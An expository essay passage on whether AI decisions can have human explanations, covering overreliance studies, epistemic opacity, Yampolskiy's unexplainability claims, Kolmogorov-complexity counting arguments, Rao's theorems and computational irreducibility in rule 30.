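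Some readers can verify an explanation that others cannot. A chemist could check each step of a reasoning trace about a chemistry problem, but most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not. On that account, they should have benefited little from the traces, yet those who saw full traces made more correct judgements than those who saw only the answer. If that result holds up in a larger study, it suggests people can learn something from an explanation they cannot verify, perhaps from signs of hesitation or confusion in the text.

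An explanation can also help someone reject an answer without showing which answer is right. Brazil's population figures were enough to refute the chatbot's claim. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can be useful when it exposes a serious flaw, but note that this is rare because machines often make mistakes for plausible reasons. They also warn that a flawed explanation doesn't prove the answer wrong. If an explanation traces a path through a wall, the maze may still have a way out, and someone who rejects the answer still has to solve the maze.

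In the maze experiments, the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken path, but nothing guarantees that a language model's wrong answer in everyday use will come with an equally visible mistake. When Bansal and colleagues needed explanations for their logic questions, one of them wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. People who saw an argument for a wrong answer did worse than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

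Kim and colleagues' results show that being able to verify an answer isn't enough. Their participants could have opened the sources but usually didn't, and even those who did still got most of the questions wrong when the chatbot was wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, where the documents were in the same window as the verdict, only three of the 208 participants opened none of them. Although the tasks differed in other ways, this suggests that small differences in effort matter. The result for the medium-sized mazes is harder to explain, because following a highlighted path should have been easier than solving the maze, yet it did not reduce overreliance. The researchers suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the explanation to save much effort, which may be true, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

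Fok and Weld's account could become circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has helped. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, which captures whether a justification helps people judge if an answer is correct. The measure is useful for comparing language models, but it cannot test Fok and Weld's claim, because it measures the benefit that the claim is supposed to predict. A better test would time one group of people solving problems and another using the explanations to check answers to the same problems. Researchers could then predict which explanations would reduce overreliance in a third group, before seeing that group's results.

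If the account is broadly right, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful, and faithfulness doesn't guarantee that it will help. For example, the full list of a network's weights describes exactly what the network computes, but no user could check an answer with it. Faithfulness matters more when people have to decide whether a system will work on new cases, because they need to know what produced its earlier answers. Palod and colleagues note that language models' accounts of their own reasoning are often a poor guide to what produced their answers.

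## What does it mean to say that a result has no human explanation?

The claim that nobody can explain a machine's answer may mean that nobody has explained it yet, or that no human ever could. Only the second meaning is about the limits of human understanding, and it is hard to test until we know what counts as an explanation and how complete it has to be.

### Opaque to whom?

The usual starting point is the philosopher Humphreys's definition of essential opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant to judging it. Study does not remove this kind of opacity, though it can remove the ordinary kind, as when an apprentice learns how a lock works. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which take so many steps so quickly that no person or group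 can reproduce or understand them in practice.

Suppose a person can check one step of arithmetic every ten seconds and never rests. Checking a million steps would take about four months, and a trillion about 317,000 years. The trillion steps are essentially opaque to a human, though not to a creature that lived long enough and forgot nothing. Everyone alive today could check them together in about 21 minutes, but each person would know only about 125 steps.

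Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. People differ in what they can follow, and some processes are harder to follow than others. If a process is essentially opaque to someone, its opacity to them cannot fall below a certain level, but its builders may still be able to reduce it.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys does not make clear what is "relevant". If we divide a climate simulation into years, there are few parts, and scientists can look at the result of each. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Beisbart proposes measuring opacity by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why an outcome arises. This is closer to what people want from an explanation, because someone could check every addition in a simulation and still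 not know why the simulated sea rose by 0.44 metres.

Humphreys's definition also applies to processes, and different processes can reach the same result. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time. Checking its steps by hand would take more than 300 years. But the first and last numbers add up to 1,000,000,001, as do the second and the second-last, and so on through half a billion pairs, so the total is 500,000,000,500,000,000. A child could follow this explanation even though no human could follow everything the program did. Humphreys allows for this too, noting that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that a simulation can only approximate. A result can therefore have a human explanation even if the process that produced it is essentially opaque.

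### Four obstacles

The simplest obstacle is secrecy, as when a company hides its scoring formula from customers. The other three obstacles might make a result unexplainable in principle, but secrecy can't, because publishing the formula would end it.

One meaning is that the computation has too many parts for a person to survey. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* gives the example of a network's weights, which are too numerous for anyone to monitor as training adjusts them. There may still be a shorter explanation that nobody has found, as there was for the sum.

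A result may also have no human explanation because the machine's workings use concepts humans lack. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results on a huge amount of tape. Nothing on the tape is labelled "turbulence" or "temperature". Someone without the concept of temperature could read all of it and not understand why an ice cube in the glass had melted. People did eventually develop that concept, so this obstacle is permanent only if a machine depends on a concept that humans could never acquire. That would be very hard to show, because for now people can't distinguish a concept they can't acquire from one they haven't acquired yet.

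The last obstacle is that no account is shorter than the computation itself. Suppose a machine shuffles a pack of 52 cards by making a million swaps from a list with no pattern, and the queen of spades ends up on top. About 38,000 of the swaps moved the queen, and we can leave out the rest. If the list really has no pattern, no principle can summarize those 38,000, so anyone who wants to know how the queen got to the top has to go through them all.

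In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke similarly distinguish fundamental opacity from contingent opacity, which people can at least partly overcome. In particle physics, they attribute the opacity of simulations to complexity and the opacity of neural networks to how the networks learn. They consider both kinds of opacity contingent.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

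In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims about systems far more intelligent than people. He accepts that people can completely explain simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy's first claim, *unexplainability*, is that some decisions made by AI systems have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His second, *incomprehensibility*, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. If "comprehensible" means comprehensible to humans, the two claims are the same. They differ only if the first also covers nonhuman listeners, and Yampolskiy does say the problem would remain if one AI system had to explain itself to another.

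To illustrate the first claim, he describes a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. A full list of the facts and their weights would be of little use to the applicant. He argues that an explanation that mentions only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

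Whether the facts left out of a short explanation could have changed the decision depends on the applicant. Suppose a simple system adds up points for 100 facts and approves anyone with a total above zero. One applicant loses 40 points for debts and gains 10 for income, and each of the other 98 facts can add or subtract at most 0.2. Together they can add at most 19.6 points, so the debts and income guarantee a refusal. An explanation that mentions only those two facts is incomplete, but it is true and enough to explain the refusal. If another applicant loses 12 points for debts and gains 10 for income, the other facts could decide the outcome, and the short explanation could mislead. In a real network the facts interact, so nobody can simply add up their effects, but some decisions may still depend on far fewer facts than others.

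Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy therefore seems to require a complete explanation, although everyday explanations are selective. He supports the first claim more generally with a counting argument that some data cannot be compressed without losing information. That argument needs a separate mathematical treatment.

For the second claim, he compares people listening to a superintelligent machine to small children who ask where babies come from and are told about storks. He suggests that any idea requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how much intelligence an idea requires. He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states and so can't fully understand a mind with many more. But something with many states can still be easy to understand. A mechanical counter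 with a thousand wheels has 10^1000 states, and anyone who understands how one wheel turns the next understands the whole counter.

Yampolskiy also says that an ideal explanation would be a proof that the decision is correct. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This answers a different question from the mortgage example, because it gives a reason to believe that the move is good without describing how the program found it. The proof is accurate and a strong player could follow it, which counts against his conclusion that no "non-trivial explanation" can be both accurate and understandable. That conclusion is much broader than his two claims, which concern only some decisions. Those claims could still be true, since other proofs may be too long for anyone to read.

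### An alien kind of justification

The writer David Weinberger is less troubled by the prospect. Philosophers have traditionally held that knowing something requires a good reason for believing it. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Weinberger argues that when we rely on a machine's model, the reason is in the model, where no human mind can grasp it. Most people can't follow a string theorist's reasons either, but Weinberger thinks a machine's reasons are different in kind. Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*, quotes him calling the machine's justification "alien" and warning that "'alien' doesn't mean 'wrong'". Weinberger suggests that machines may come closer to the truth than people can. By 2021 he was calling the inexplicability of these models "not a drawback but a truth", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021).

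Weinberger may be looking for the justification in the wrong place. As with the loan program, a record of accurate predictions is a reason to believe the next prediction. This is a familiar kind of justification, even if the mechanism behind the predictions is alien. Someone who thinks that a good record is not enough will still agree with Weinberger that something is missing.

He also suggests that the world may be too intricate for human principles. The success of a complicated model is weak evidence for this. Astronomers once predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with systems of circles upon circles, but Kepler found that ellipses were simpler and more accurate.

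### Can better construction remove opacity?

*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (Newman, 2015) argues that large programs are opaque because people build them badly. Programmers under pressure add quick fixes that nobody fully understands, and later programmers build on them. If they divided the program into parts with clear boundaries, people could understand and test each part separately. Newman cites research on a large, long-lived system in which faults that spanned several parts took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults confined to one. The faults that spanned several parts were also six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next.

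Newman concedes that nobody can check every route through a large program, but thinks well-built software makes this unnecessary. A program with 27 independent yes-or-no branches has more than 134 million possible routes. If each branch sits in its own part and the parts don't affect one another, 54 tests are enough, two for each branch. However, the parts of a climate model affect one another, because the ocean warms the air and the air moves the ocean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) describes Symons and Horner's argument that scientists cannot work out how errors are distributed in such software without testing every route, which is not feasible.

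Newman's argument works best for programs that people write. Nobody decides in advance what each part of a neural network will do, because training sets the weights. Engineers choose the number of layers, but this doesn't divide the work into parts that a person could check one by one. Newman's remedy would apply to a network only if researchers could find such parts after training, or train the network to have them.

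### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, accepts that networks are opaque but argues that a lack of evidence linking the model to the thing it is supposed to be about is a bigger obstacle to learning about the world with it. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the coins separate into clusters. Everyone can see how the model works, but to explain why any real city is segregated, researchers also needed evidence that people choose homes this way.

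Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes surprisingly badly, and its designers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups. Its predictions may therefore reflect doctors' decisions to order tests as well as the diseases themselves, so they are a poor guide to why people fall ill.

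The third network classified people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time. Its designers took this as support for a theory that sexual orientation depends on hormones before birth. But the network also picked up grooming and the way people pose, which those hormones don't explain. Sullivan concludes that the network, despite its accuracy, gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

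The comparison supports her view that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. To test whether opacity matters, we would need to compare an opaque model with a transparent one backed by equally good evidence. In the skin cancer case, much of the understanding seems to come from what dermatologists already knew.

Sullivan concedes that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs will struggle to understand anything with it. She also accepts that the network's own workings can remain unexplained. Her reply therefore concerns why something is true of the world, and leaves open whether anyone can explain what in the machine produced a particular answer.

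### People cannot explain themselves either

Most people can recognize a friend's face instantly but can't say how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can't fully put into words. Human judgement would therefore also fail a standard that required a complete account of the process. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that scientific conclusions drawn from evidence are always somewhat uncertain, even when humans do all the work, so it may be too demanding to require full transparency from AI before trusting it.

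Yampolskiy agrees that people can't explain how they recognize faces, and adds that they often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. He takes this as a sign that every sufficiently complex intelligence is unexplainable, but it shows only that people can't explain their own recognition by thinking about it. Psychologists and neuroscientists can study recognition from outside and may be able to explain it. Similarly, researchers who examine a language model's weights may be able to explain its answer even when the model's own account is poor.

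The comparison with people makes Yampolskiy's demand look unreasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet it. People can also check one another's tacit judgements in ways that may not work with a machine. If someone says they have spotted an old friend across the street, we can go over and ask the friend's name.

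## Can it be proved that some results have no short explanation?

One short line of code can print "01" a million times, but the results of a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently found a way to measure this difference. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Researchers count this length in bits, or binary digits, and a typed character usually takes eight bits.

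An object's complexity depends slightly on the programming language. Adding a translator to a program lets it run in another language, so switching languages changes the complexity by at most about the translator's length. If a function needs a million bits in one language, a program for it in another language can't fit on a page unless the translator is nearly a million bits long.

### There are more rules than explanations

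Suppose a bank decides on loans using 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a job. These facts can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A rule gives a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The bank can state any rule by listing its answers in order, which takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 pages if a page holds 8,000 bits (1,000 characters).

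To see how many rules fit on one page, we can count programs. There is one program with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on. The number with at most *k* bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

Fewer than 2^8,001 programs therefore fit on a page, and each computes at most one rule, so the share of rules with a program that fits on a page is less than 1 in 2^1,040,575, a number with more than 313,000 digits. Even small savings are rare, since fewer than one rule in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the full list of answers.

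The argument also applies to explanations in English, equations or diagrams. There are fewer than 2^8,001 explanations of at most 8,000 bits, and a given reader will take each one to describe at most one rule.

The bank might accept an explanation that is wrong in 10% of cases. One explanation can then serve for every rule that differs from it in at most 104,857 cases, and there are about 2^491,800 of those. Covering all the rules still takes at least 2^556,800 explanations, so a typical rule needs about 557,000 bits. In general, for *N* cases and a share of errors *e* below one half, the number of bits is roughly

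N × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and H(0.1) is about 0.469. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that the number of explanations required is close to this minimum, so 557,000 bits is also nearly enough.

That is about 70 pages, which a patient person could read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that someone reading day and night at an ordinary speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that speed, a few more inputs make a large difference:

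| Yes-or-no inputs | Cases | Bits for a typical rule, with 10% error | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 557,000 | just over an hour |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 570 million | about seven weeks |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 584 billion | about 146 years |

So it can be proved that some results have no short explanation. Almost every yes-or-no rule with 40 inputs has no explanation that a person could read in a lifetime, even if we allow it to be wrong in one case out of ten.

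### What Rao's theorems add

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies these ideas to AI. Rao treats an AI system as a function *f*, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. Three definitions do most of the work:

- I_k = {g : K(g) ≤ k}, the class of explanations with complexity at most *k*.
- ε_f(k) is the least error that any explanation in I_k can achieve.
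- κ_f(δ) is the smallest *k* for which some explanation in I_k has an error of at most δ.

The error can be the average over the inputs or the largest on any input. With average error, κ_f(0.1) is about 557,000 bits for a typical 20-input rule. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* had already defined the same trade-off for lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding some detail.

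Several of Rao's theorems follow almost directly from these definitions. Allowing longer explanations can't increase the least error, because the shorter ones are still available. An explanation that is right for every input needs K(f) bits, because it computes the same function as *f*. Under the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a constant, then *g* differs from *f* on at least one input. If *g* matched *f* everywhere, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program.

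A difference on one input may not matter much. Suppose the bank's rule is to lend to anyone with a job, except that 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations, chosen without any pattern, get the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes more than 11,000 bits, so the full rule doesn't fit on a page. But "people with jobs get loans" is right in 99.9% of the combinations.

Rao's theorem about random rules is more substantial, because it concerns the size of the error. Its proof shows that for a random yes-or-no rule, explanations up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. For 20 inputs, that limit is about 189,000 bits, which is still about 24 pages. The theorem as stated goes too far, because it extends this result to explanations nearly as long as the full list. For 20 inputs, someone could write down the answers for 60%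 of the cases and give the more common answer for the rest, which would take about 629,000 bits and be wrong in at most 20% of cases.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. For a function with *d* numerical inputs, each between 0 and 1,

κ_f(δ) = O((L/δ)^d log(L/δ))

where O means that the quantity grows no faster than the expression in brackets. The proof divides the space of inputs into small cells and records one value for each. If ten divisions per input are enough, three inputs require 1,000 cells and ten inputs require 10 billion. If the real data occupy only a small part of that space, far fewer cells may do. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 measurements that really vary in only about ten ways, in which case the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

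This formula gives the length of an explanation that is sure to work, but a shorter one may exist. Rao offers a second theorem to show that the rapid growth is unavoidable, but the theorem is false. A function that always gives the same output is smooth and has a one-line explanation, however many inputs it has. Exponential growth is the worst case, and it does occur for some functions. We can show this by varying the values in different cells almost independently and counting the possibilities, as with the bank's rules.

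Explaining a system's behaviour near a single input can take much less. Within a distance *r* of an input x₀, Rao's result is

κ_f^local(δ, x₀) = O(log(Lr/δ))

For example, if small changes to Lucie's application can't move her credit score by more than two points, then "applicants this similar to Lucie score about 480" is accurate to within two points and takes only one number. The proof is sound when the neighbourhood's radius *r* is at most δ/L, where δ is the allowed error and L is the limit on how fast the score can change, because one value is then accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the area into pieces but doesn't count the bits the program needs to store a value for each piece. The statement about Lucie's neighbours is short and true, but it doesn't tell her why they score about 480.

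### Trained networks are not typical rules

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses a counting argument to show that as programs get longer, the fraction with a much shorter algorithm behind them tends to zero. Seiller therefore suggests that we should not expect to find short algorithms in "generic parameter configurations" of a neural network. This is reasonable for weights chosen at random, but training doesn't choose them that way.

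Suppose the bank trains a network on 10,000 past applications, each with 20 yes-or-no facts and an outcome, for a total of 210,000 bits. Anyone who has the data, the training program and the starting weights can rebuild the network exactly, so its complexity can't be much more than their combined length. If the program and a recipe for the starting weights take another 100,000 bits, the total is about 310,000 bits, much less than the 557,000 it takes to describe a typical rule even with 10% error. The network therefore can't be a typical rule.

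We can learn little about a large language model from the same calculation, because its training data are much longer than the list of its weights. But there is other evidence that training favours simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this tendency as well documented. They argue that networks learn simple shortcuts first, and move to more complex patterns only when there are enough data to justify the extra complexity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses similar findings by Mingard and colleagues, but notes that they apply to certain networks under certain conditions.

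A network can be far simpler than a typical rule and still be too complex for a person to understand. A language model that has learned millions of unrelated facts must store them, and simplicity bias won't compress them into a page.

Suzuki and Wang avoid assuming that the model is random, and start from the difficulty of the task instead. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the correct answer *y* when given the question *x*. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to that answer, and let *e* be a complete explanation of how the model responds to *x*, measured in bits. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

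−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of e ≥ C(y|x)

The first term is small when the model is good at the task. The inequality holds because the explanation and a short code can together reproduce the answer. The explanation gives the model's probability for every possible answer, and a standard coding method then picks out the correct one using about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. If an answer needs 10,000 bits and the first term is 2,000 bits, a complete explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits, or a page.

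Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI system which performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. But C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces answer y from input x, can't be much larger than the answer itself, because a program can simply print the answer. The theorem therefore sets almost no minimum length for explaining a yes-or-no loan decision, and a minimum of at most about a page for explaining a page-long reply. It could set a much higher minimum for long outputs such as detailed images. Suzuki and Wang also accept that no calculation can confirm the hypothesis that real tasks are complex in the required sense.

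### A short description can be hard to understand

Kolmogorov complexity measures length, which is a poor guide to how hard something is to understand. The bank's data and training program are a fairly short description of its network, but they would not help Lucie understand why it refused her. A telephone directory has no short description, because nobody can work out people's numbers from their names, but anyone can use it and see where a number came from. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's remark that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand.

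*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, describes a network with 432 weights that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. The task takes one sentence to state, and the weights, at 32 bits each, fit on two pages. ARC's researchers still could not fully understand the network. By their standard, that would require deducing its accuracy from its weights without testing it on samples. The largest network they more or less understood had 32 weights. A LessWrong reader replied that they had been drawn into interpreting the model, but in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

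Ordinary code can be just as hard to understand. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a program, found by an automated search, that predicts activity in a simulated zebrafish brain. People can read every line, but the program makes its predictions using 256 internal numbers with no clear relation to the fish's neural circuit. Some other short programs are easy to read, but people can find out what they do only by running them.

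### The refused loan

To support his claim that some AI decisions are unexplainable, Yampolskiy represents each decision, with the data and the model behind it, as a whole number. No method can shorten every number without losing information, so he concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation simpler than the model.

Counting shows that some numbers can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that the numbers for real loan decisions are among them. Yampolskiy's encoding also includes the whole model, so it contains a lot that made no difference to the applicant. He adds that an AI system could stick to decisions it can explain, but would then make worse decisions. This is true only if the best decision is sometimes unexplainable, which is what he is trying to show.

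Even in his mortgage example, where a network uses 100 facts about an applicant, a short explanation can be accurate. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "With 5,000 more income, you would have got the loan." The bank can check this by running the network again with the higher income and the other 99 facts unchanged. If the answer changes, the statement is exactly true, even though it doesn't mention the others.

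Statements like this, called counterfactual explanations, exist even for rules with no pattern. In a random rule with 20 yes-or-no facts, each case has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one fact. The chance that all 20 get the same answer as that case is 1 in 1,048,576. The rule covers 1,048,576 cases, so on average only one has no single change that would reverse the decision. Stating the whole rule may take 131 pages, but almost every decision it makes has an exact one-sentence counterfactual.

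This also shows that a counterfactual may explain very little. In a random rule, about half of the 20 possible changes would reverse a given decision, and knowing one of them doesn't help us predict the decision for the next applicant. Even with a sensible rule, a counterfactual can mislead. If an applicant changes jobs to earn the extra 5,000, the bank may then refuse them for being new in the job.

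Yampolskiy's point is stronger against explanations in which a few facts determine the answer, whatever the other facts are. If we fix two of the 20 facts in a random rule, the other 18 can still combine in 262,144 ways, and about half of these combinations lead to each answer, so no two facts determine it. The points system discussed earlier allowed such an explanation for some applicants because its rule was not random.

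### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a bolder claim that doesn't rely on counting. Cheng compares language models with expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s and applied if-then rules that programmers had collected by interviewing human experts. In outline, the argument is:

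1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes what it does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't match the model, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng's evidence for the fourth step is the history of expert systems, which worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. That history covers only the rules people have written so far, but the argument depends on a claim about every set of rules that anyone could write. Similarly, early chess programs lost to strong players, but this did not show that no program could beat them.

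At least one set of rules does match the model. Yampolskiy notes that people can in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements that gives the same answers. If Cheng replied that nobody could understand such a tree, the fourth step would have to be that no *understandable* set of rules can match a language model, which is very close to the conclusion.

Cheng concedes that a thick enough manual could "in theory" describe anything, but later argues that the obstacle is structure, not length. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a character in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with great skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. According to Cheng, separate rules can't capture quantities that continuously affect one another.

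Equations routinely describe such quantities. Every planet in the solar system pulls on all the others, and Newton's laws describe this in a few lines. Language models are also less continuous than the comparison suggests. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the weights and the code that runs them are already an exact written description of the model, though one that is hard to understand.

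Even if the argument worked, it would show only that rules can't capture *everything* a language model does. Some of the model's valuable abilities might still have good explanations. The failure of expert systems better supports the narrower claim that much of what experts know is tacit.

Cheng and Yampolskiy also appeal to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Cheng takes this to mean that a complex system can't fully describe itself. But a program can print its own code, and Gödel's proof depends on arithmetic being able to describe its own rules. Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical conjectures, some of which have no proof. But a record of a machine's steps always proves that the machine produced its output. It may be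 impossible to prove that the output was *right*, but this is also true of many human decisions.

### Can anyone prove it about a particular system?

The theorems imply that some systems could never comply with a law requiring a short explanation that matched their behaviour in every possible case. Rao goes further than the theorems support, concluding that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction of this kind, because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But users can often interpret an output without a description of what the system would do in every other case.

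It would also be very hard to show that a particular system was one of those that could not comply, because that means ruling out every short program that could serve as an explanation. In the 1970s Chaitin showed that this is impossible when the programs to be ruled out go beyond a certain length. Suppose someone could prove, from the usual axioms of mathematics, that a particular 20-input rule needs more than a million bits to describe. A program could then search through all possible proofs for the first one of this kind and print the rule it was about. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the rule would have a short description, which contradicts the proof. Nearly every 20-input rule does need more than a million bits, but nobody can prove it of any particular one.

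Chaitin's argument relies on a program that might run for an extremely long time, but people can only follow explanations with a limited number of steps. If the number of steps is limited, a computer could in principle test every program that fits on a page and show that none of them computes the rule. But there are nearly 2^8,001 such programs, which is too many to test in practice.

Proofs become much easier if we fix the form of the explanation. Take the rule that outputs yes when an odd number of the 20 facts are true. A decision tree, which checks one fact at a time, has to check all 20 before reaching an answer, because any unchecked fact could change the result. It therefore needs 1,048,576 endpoints. This proves that the rule has no small decision tree, even though it can be stated in one short sentence.

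## Are there predictions that no shortcut can reach?

A result can take a long time to compute even when the rule behind it is short. One line of code can generate a certain column of a million black and white cells, so the column's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But nobody knows how to find the colour of the last cell without working out billions of others first. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running its steps. He thinks such processes are common, and that because of them we should not expect a general account of what trained neural networks do.

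### Two rules and one black cell

The column comes from a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule for producing the next row. In the 256 simplest automata, each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, two of these rules are:

- Rule 90: new cell = left XOR right
- Rule 30: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

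XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is. These are the first eight rows that each rule produces from a single black cell:

```
Rule 90             Rule 30
.......#.......     .......#.......
......#.#......     ......###......
.....#...#.....     .....##..#.....
....#.#.#.#....     ....##.####....
...#.......#...     ...##..#...#...
..#.#.....#.#..     ..##.####.###..
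.#...#...#...#.     .##..#....#..#.
#.#.#.#.#.#.#.#     ##.####..######
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut. In Pascal's triangle, each number is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd when exactly one of those two is odd. The odd numbers therefore fall in the same places as rule 90's black cells. We number the rows from 0, and in each row we number every second cell from 0, starting at the left edge. Cell *k* of row *t* is then black when the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*) is odd. In row 6 the coefficients are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1. Four of these are odd, so the row has four black cells.

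C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary position where *k* has a 1, so comparing their digits gives a cell's colour without calculating a huge coefficient. A million has 20 binary digits, so 20 comparisons are enough for any cell in row one million.

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30. With XOR alone, the effects of separate cells add up, which is why Pascal's triangle works. With rule 30's OR, the effects don't simply add up, because a black centre cell makes the cell to its right irrelevant. The column running down from the first cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Finding its colour in row *n* by running the rule takes about *n*²/2 cell updates, or half a trillion for row one million.

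### What mathematicians have proved about rule 30

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this centre column. Does it ever start repeating? Are black and white equally common in the long run? Does finding the *n*th cell always take at least about *n* steps? All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's website.

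Researchers have made the most progress on the first question. Computers have found no repetition in the centre column's first billion cells, and Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. For neighbouring columns, the proof works from right to left. Rearranging the formula gives left = new XOR (centre OR right), so two neighbouring columns determine every column to their left, one at a time. If both eventually repeated every *p* rows, every column further left would do the same from the row where the repetition began. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than *p* rows after that and then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, which a column repeating every *p* rows could not do. The proof needs two columns, so it doesn't rule out the centre column repeating on its own.

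Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column can settle permanently into one colour if the first row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. If a column stayed black, the sideways formula would make its left neighbour stay white, so it is enough to rule out white. A column can stay white only if the row has infinitely many black cells to the left. Whether a column can end up alternating between black and white, the next simplest possibility, is still open.

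On the second question, the first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones, about 25,000 more than half. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss half by about 16,000, so the column looks like coin tossing, but this is not a proof. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if the first row is random, every later cell has exactly a one-half chance of being black. The printed proof relies on the false lemma that a fair coin XORed with anything is still fair (a coin XORed with itself always gives 0). The result is still true, because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect a given cell always flips that cell, so exactly half of the starting rows make it black. But a single black cell is only one of those starting rows, so the theorem doesn't determine how often black appears in its column.

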